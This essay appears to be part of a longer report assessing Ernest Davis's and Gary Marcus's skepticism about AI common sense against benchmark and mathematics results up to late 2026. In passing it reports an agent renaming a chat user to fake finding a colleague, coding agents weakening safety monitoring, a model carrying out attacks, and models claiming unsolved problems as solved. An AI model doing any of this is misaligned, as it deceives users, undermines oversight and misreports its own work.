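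Films are harder for models. For *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Movies?* (2025), Zaranis, Farinhas and colleagues wrote 868 pairs of claims about 53 films. In each pair, one claim is true and the other is a slightly altered, false version. A model gets credit only if it judges both correctly. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 63.8% with pictures and subtitles, 58.9% with subtitles alone and 37.9% with pictures alone, so it relied mostly on the dialogue. People scored 84.1% from memory after watching the film. Most of the models that the researchers retested did better when they saw only the relevant part of the film, which suggests that finding the right moment is part of the difficulty.

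A test in August 2026 produced a similar gap. For *Evaluating Multimodal Narrative Understanding of Popular Hollywood Films*, Bamman, Chang and colleagues (2026) wrote multiple-choice questions about 61 popular films. They first asked three leading models to answer from each film's title and year alone. The models got about 40% right, well above the 25% expected from guessing, so the researchers removed questions until the score fell to about 25%.

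| Test | Chance | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detective cases, scored 0–3 (Leelawat and Griffin) | – | 2.14 | 1.43 average, 1.80 best |
| Pairs of claims about films (Zaranis and colleagues) | 25% | 63.8% | 84.1% |
| Questions about films (Bamman and colleagues) | 25% | 61.1% | 82.0% |

The human score in the last row comes from a sample of ten films, apparently before the researchers removed any questions, so the true gap may differ somewhat. Davis never said how well a program would have to do. Models have probably met any standard for stories that he could have had in mind in 2019. They can also answer questions about films, but much less reliably than people.

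Even for stories, the tests cover only part of what readers do. *NarraBench* (2025) criticises existing narrative benchmarks for focusing on questions about the story that have one fixed answer. Such questions leave out much of how a story is told and from whose point of view.

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) reviews studies that found other weaknesses. Models changed their answers when researchers reworded a problem without changing its logic. Older information interferes with a model's recall of newer updates much more than it does with a person's. Models that pass standard tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs may fail after small changes to the story. Marcus and Davis found a cruder sensitivity to wording in 2018, when they asked a Google book-search tool who betrayed his teacher for 30 pieces of silver. Six of its twenty answers named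 Judas, but none did when they asked who "sold out" his teacher for 30 coins. Much of the survey's evidence comes from models as old as GPT-4 and o1-mini, so it is a better guide to which failures to look for than to how common they are in the models of late 2026.

### Whether the turnaround has happened

*Reasoning models*, which are language models that developers have further trained to work through a problem in writing before answering, contributed a lot to the detective results. Leelawat and Griffin attribute about half of the improvement they measured in 2025 to this change. People disagree about whether it counts as Davis's turnaround.

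One side says it does not, because reasoning models still use deep learning. The developers of DeepSeek-R1, for instance, rewarded a neural network for correct answers and readable steps. This is reinforcement learning, which Long mentioned along with deep learning when he asked Davis what the current direction was. On this view, the field continued in the direction Davis criticised and got much further than he expected.

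Marcus argues that the field did change. Many current systems can write and run computer code or call on other symbolic tools, which are programs that apply explicit rules to symbols, as logic does. He says he had been asking for neural networks to be combined with such tools. He and Davis had earlier been sceptical of how well these combinations worked, and in October 2023 they wrote an article headlined "Getting GPT to work with external tools is harder than you think".

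Marcus's argument is strongest for tasks such as long calculations, which the tool largely carries out. It is a weaker defence of what Davis told Long, because Davis asked researchers to engage with meaning and commonsense knowledge. A program that runs code contains no knowledge of wallets or pockets, and it is little help in understanding a detective story.

Both sides' accounts make the fifty-year estimate harder to defend. If the turnaround came in the mid-2020s, two or three decades of further work would end in the 2040s or 2050s, well before 2069. If there was no turnaround and deep learning has come this far anyway, Davis loses his main reason for expecting a long delay. The estimate is more plausible if models earned the new scores, like the Winograd scores, without the broad common sense that people have. The gap on films and the failures after rewording are some evidence for this.

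The estimate is also for AI that matches people "across the board", and the results so far are uneven. The best models score higher than people on tests about detective stories but well below them on tests about films. Davis expected something like this in 2015, when he wrote that programs for answering science questions would, for the foreseeable future, be capable of superhuman calculation one minute and subhuman confusion the next. These tests also don't cover physical jobs like the robot waiter's.

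## What Davis and Marcus have written about language models since 2020

Since the interview, Davis has approached AI mostly by writing small sets of problems, running them on new models, and publishing the questions with his comments on the answers. *Reports on Informal Experiments* lists fourteen such tests between 2016 and July 2025, on subjects including translation, rhyme, and pictures of bicycles. Four of them show how his opinion of language models changed.

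### Four tests

The earliest of the four, *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020), reported 157 runs in which GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, had to continue a short text. There were about 80 distinct texts, nearly all run at two settings. Douglas Summers-Stay ran the tests because OpenAI had refused Marcus and Davis access. The pair wrote the texts to be hard and dropped any that a game powered by GPT-3 had already continued sensibly. In one, a thirsty person with a bad cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued: "You are now dead."

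Marcus and Davis classed 71 of the continuations as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed. They called these numbers "essentially meaningless" because of how they had picked the texts, and asked researchers not to use the collection as a benchmark.

Davis and Marcus repeated their 2020 test themselves in June 2022, on a newer version of GPT-3. In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022), they counted 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers among 80 texts. The success rate had risen from 45% to 50%, but chance could easily produce that difference with so few texts. They found that the errors were subtler and that the model rambled much less, but it did worse on some problems. In one, six frogs sit on a log, two leave and three join. The 2020 version correctly answered seven, while the 2022 version answered five.

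Davis's next test covered science and mathematics. For *Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins* (2023), he and Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then on leave at OpenAI, wrote 105 original problems at high school and college level. Aaronson wrote 20 of them. GPT-4 could use either Wolfram Alpha, a mathematical answer engine, or Code Interpreter, which runs programs the model writes. Davis and Aaronson marked every answer by hand and gave some partial credit.

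Eight of the questions are about what an astronaut on the moon would see during an eclipse. During a total lunar eclipse, for instance, an astronaut in the Sea of Tranquility who looks towards the earth would see its night side blocking the sun. GPT-4 got two of the eight right with one tool and three with the other, while guessing would get one right. Davis and Aaronson guessed that it performed overall like a "middling undergraduate student", but with odd gaps. It solved some problems that strong students find hard and failed some that schoolchildren should find easy.

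In September 2024 Davis gave the same problems to o1-preview, OpenAI's first public reasoning model. He found it "very much stronger", and probably comparable to a strong mathematics or physics student with a calculator and Wikipedia (Davis 2024, *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems*).

| Problem set | Problems | GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha | GPT-4 with Code Interpreter | o1-preview |
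|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davis's numerical problems | 32 | 8.25 | 10 | 24 |
| Davis's problems without calculation | 53 | 30.7 | 34.2 | 48 |
| Aaronson's numerical problems | 20 | 14.3 | 13.8 | 18 |

Guessing would score 22.6 in the middle row, so GPT-4's results there were weaker than they look. o1-preview's score of 24 includes two near misses that Davis counted as right. Most of its errors involved spatial reasoning. It answered the eclipse questions correctly for an astronaut in the Sea of Tranquility, then gave the same answers for an astronaut on the far side of the moon, who cannot see the earth.

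The problems had been online for a year by then, though Davis doubted that this had helped the model much. In June 2025 he wrote a new set of twenty mathematics problems, keeping three from the earlier tests, and described them in *A set of 20 handcrafted problems* (Davis, 2025). He wanted problems that a talented but not stellar mathematics student could solve, and that were unlike the usual textbook exercises. Of three ChatGPT variants, o4-mini-high with web search did best, scoring about 83%. Without web search it scored 65%, and o3 scored between 68% and 78%, depending on how generous the marker was.

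All three models failed a problem whose answer Davis thought visually obvious. Line 1 cuts two shapes in half, one far to the left and one far to the right. Line 2 has a third of the left shape and three quarters of the right shape below it. The models had to say where the lines could cross. Line 2 must run lower than line 1 through the left shape and higher through the right one, so the lines must cross somewhere between the shapes' outer edges. The models answered that the lines could cross anywhere.

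Davis described himself as a "notorious AI-skeptic" who had done his best to confuse the models, and concluded that the best one had largely mastered mathematics at this level. He wrote that it would now be laborious to collect many such problems that it gets wrong.

That is a large concession, but it concerns college mathematics. The everyday stories about juice and frogs are closer to what Davis had in mind in 2019, and his list includes no rerun of them after 2022.

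### Common sense and agents

In *AI still lacks “common” sense, 70 years later* (January 2025), Marcus and Davis looked at three popular ways of giving machines common sense and rejected them all.

Marcus and Davis argued that simulation, of the kind that makes objects fall and bounce in video games, works well only under four conditions: the task is to predict something, an accurate physical model exists, accurate information about the objects is available, and a precise prediction is useful. Everyday problems often don't meet at least one of these conditions. For example, someone who shakes a closed box of marbles knows that none will get out, even without knowing where any of them is. A simulator would need the marbles' positions and would calculate far more detail than the question requires.

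Another approach is to train a language model on enough text and let common sense emerge. To assess this approach, they used Davis's results with o1-preview. The model could write and run programs that do geometry, yet it wrongly placed the earth in the sky of an astronaut on the far side of the moon and confused a pendulum's upswing with its downswing. They accepted that developers can fix any one example, but said that "examples keep rolling in because no robust solution has been found."

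The third approach relies on video generators such as OpenAI's Sora, which the investor Marc Andreessen had credited with understanding three-dimensional reality. Marcus and Davis pointed to Sora's faulty videos of people blowing out a candle and tearing a sheet of paper in half. Sora produced only a stream of images, whereas a game engine keeps track of separate objects and their properties. They saw little reason to think a robot could plan with Sora.

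They ended by predicting that AI agents, which companies were then promising for 2025, "will not work well until major progress is made in common sense". They added that this progress might require wholesale revisions in how researchers approach AI. As evidence, they cited a new test of 175 office tasks, on which the best model, Claude 3.5, succeeded 24% of the time. One agent could not find the colleague it needed to ask a question on the office chat system, so it renamed another user to that colleague's name.

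By late 2026 the forecast looks wrong about programming. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, while engineers increasingly directed and reviewed the work. No company could work that way with an agent that failed three tasks in four. Marcus and Davis could answer that common sense has made major progress since January 2025, and the detective-story scores would support them. But in that case the progress came without wholesale revisions. Reasoning models might count as such a revision, but o1 was already a reasoning model when they wrote.

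The forecast has been more accurate about whether agents understand what a person would want. The OpenAI coding agents that weakened safety monitoring made a mistake rather like renaming the chat user. A lack of common sense explains the attacks by Mythos 5 less well, because that model could often identify the harm.

### Mathematics, from the Olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

Davis and Marcus published three essays on AI and mathematics in 2025, and the field overtook them within sixteen months.

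The February essay, *AlphaGeometry2*, was the most positive. It discussed a Google DeepMind system of the same name that had solved 42 of the 50 geometry problems set at the International Mathematical Olympiad between 2000 and 2024, slightly better than the average gold medallist. Davis and Marcus explained that the system's core is a symbolic prover, which derives conclusions from axioms much as Euclid did. Such provers get stuck when a proof needs an extra line or point that the problem doesn't mention, so a language model, trained on a huge set of automatically generated proofs, suggests what to add.

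They welcomed this combination of neural networks and explicit rules, which they had long recommended. They also pointed out that people had translated the problems into the system's notation. AI managed to translate only 30 of the 50, so a fully automatic system would have solved at most 60%. Many easy school problems could not be written in that notation at all.

In April they turned to language models working alone. Researchers had given six leading models the problems of the US Mathematical Olympiad within hours of the contest, before the answers could leak into training data. No model scored above 5%. In *Reports of LLMs mastering math have been greatly exaggerated*, Davis and Marcus were less troubled by the low scores than by the models always presenting the problem as solved. Human contestants usually know when they have failed. Davis and Marcus saw the challenge as getting a model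 to write "I give up" when it could not solve a problem.

Four months after that contest, experimental models from OpenAI and DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. In *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, Davis and Marcus (2025) called this "awfully impressive", but noted that 26 high school students had done better. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted that there would be world-class AI mathematicians within a year, which they called "pure fantasy". By their count, AI had autonomously proved only one theorem of middling importance, in 1996.

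Many others were also cautious that summer. Epoch AI argued in *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) that the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve. The programmer Simon Willison quoted the mathematician Daniel Litt, who asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and answered, "Obviously not."

In May 2026 an OpenAI model refuted a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly the same distance apart. Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* recounts that OpenAI announced results on ten more problems in August. Scores also rose on Epoch AI's FrontierMath, a benchmark of problems that take specialists hours or days. Live Science's *Mathematicians devised novel problems to challenge advanced AIs' reasoning skills* reported that the leading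 models of the time solved fewer than 2% of them. In September 2026, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest part.

Then, on 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians ran the proof through several checkers the next day, and it passed, but nobody can yet read it as an explanation. When Alpöge tried to produce a version for people, it ran to more than 250,000 pages, and *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) quotes him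 calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

Schmidt's year had probably ended before the biggest of these results, so a strict scorer might still mark his prediction wrong. But it missed by months at most, and "pure fantasy" was a bad description. Davis had been more careful in *AI and the International Mathematical Olympiad*, a set of comic verses about an earlier DeepMind system. He wrote that AI was "not a patch on human beings at the present date", and declined to guess whether that would last forever, for a century, or for less than a decade.

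Davis and Marcus had praised DeepMind's provers because a symbolic checker can reject a false proof however convincing it looks. They were right, and it mattered in November, when this kind of checking let mathematicians accept the Riemann proof within a day without being able to read it. The complaint about models that never give up also persists. Mathematicians who signed the Leiden Declaration in 2026 warned that AI produces plausible but incorrect proofs.

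### Does fixing the examples fix the problem?

Critics of Marcus and Davis object that newer models soon succeed at the tasks that the pair report models failing. An early version of this objection appears in *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?*, a LessWrong post whose writer tried the examples Marcus had used against GPT-2 and found that GPT-3 handled all of them well.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, developed the argument in 2022, after rerunning six of the 2020 failures on the newer GPT-3 and getting four correct answers. Marcus agreed that each model was better than the last, and he could not name any kind of reasoning problem that larger models would never solve. Given this, Alexander asked why Marcus was confident that the improvement would stop short of human level. Alexander also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73% to GPT-3's 63%, and asked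 whether a child who makes such mistakes has no model of the world. He thought there was a nearly even chance that scale alone would be enough.

One critic, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, wrote in 2025 that GPT-3 got most of the GPT-2 list right and that GPT-4 got most of a later list of 15 problems right. Marcus had just published a new set of failures from the free version of ChatGPT, which left several states out of a table that was supposed to include all fifty. Todd gave the same task to o1, which cost $20 a month, and it listed every state. He agreed with Marcus that agents were not yet working well.

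Davis and Marcus had a good answer to Alexander's six examples. Retesting only the failures can reveal improvement but never deterioration, and the frog example shows that deterioration happens. Marcus replies more broadly that fixing examples does not fix the class of errors they come from. Mind Matters' *Tech writer accuses AI skeptics of offering “phony comfort”* (2024) quotes him saying that the examples he and Davis published in 2020 are presumably in the training data by now, and that none of the weaknesses behind them, such as those in physical or psychological reasoning, "has been remotely robustly solved".

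The reply is reasonable, but Marcus should say what would make him give it up. A bet he offered Alexander in 2022 doesn't settle that. He offered to bet that within a day of getting GPT-4, he and Davis would find lots of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning. Alexander declined because he expected the same. A model that got 99% of such questions right would still fail about ten times in a thousand tries, and two experts looking for failures would find them more often than chance.

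Davis's test of July 2025 suggests a fairer standard. He named the kind of problem in advance, wrote mostly new examples, kept those the models solved, and asked how much work it would take to find many they could not. By that standard, the class of errors in college mathematics was largely fixed, and training on published answers cannot explain the improvement. The same procedure would work for everyday reasoning. Someone would write a few hundred new stories like the one about the juice, without discarding those a model handles, give them to people and to current models, and repeat the test a year later with fresh stories and reworded versions. Marcus's reply would be wrong for that class of errors if the models matched people each time, and right if they did well on the old stories but badly on the new ones. In 2022 Alexander forecast something close to this, giving a 66% chance that before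 2030 a language model would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, perhaps beating a ten-year-old.

### Whether Davis has changed his mind about danger

Davis is not known to have revised the estimate he gave Long. As of February 2026, the latest joint article with Marcus that Davis listed was the one on the Olympiad gold medals. His list *Book and Article Reviews* includes his reviews of *On the Edge*, Nate Silver's book on risk-taking, from December 2024, and of *Empire of AI*, Karen Hao's book on OpenAI, from October 2025. No title on either list suggests a new view of autonomous AI, but titles are weak evidence because Davis could have described a change of mind in one paragraph of a review.

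Davis's comments on danger since 2019 fit the ranking he gave then. In the April 2025 essay, he and Marcus called the models' failure to indicate when they lack an answer "one of their most dangerous characteristics". They expected serious trouble if people came to rely on such systems for difficult questions before anyone fixed this. Davis had described this kind of harm from bad design to Long. He has also reviewed several other books about what companies do with computers, including facial recognition and the surveillance of truck drivers.

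Marcus wrote *Taming Silicon Valley* and many of his Substack posts alone, so they don't establish what Davis thinks. Davis can agree with Marcus about language models without sharing his views on regulation or catastrophe.

Davis told Long that startling progress in machine understanding was one of the things that would change his views. In July 2025 he called the best model's success at mathematics remarkable, but he thought its mistakes revealed significant gaps in its understanding. Someone who reads the results that way can keep the 2019 estimate.
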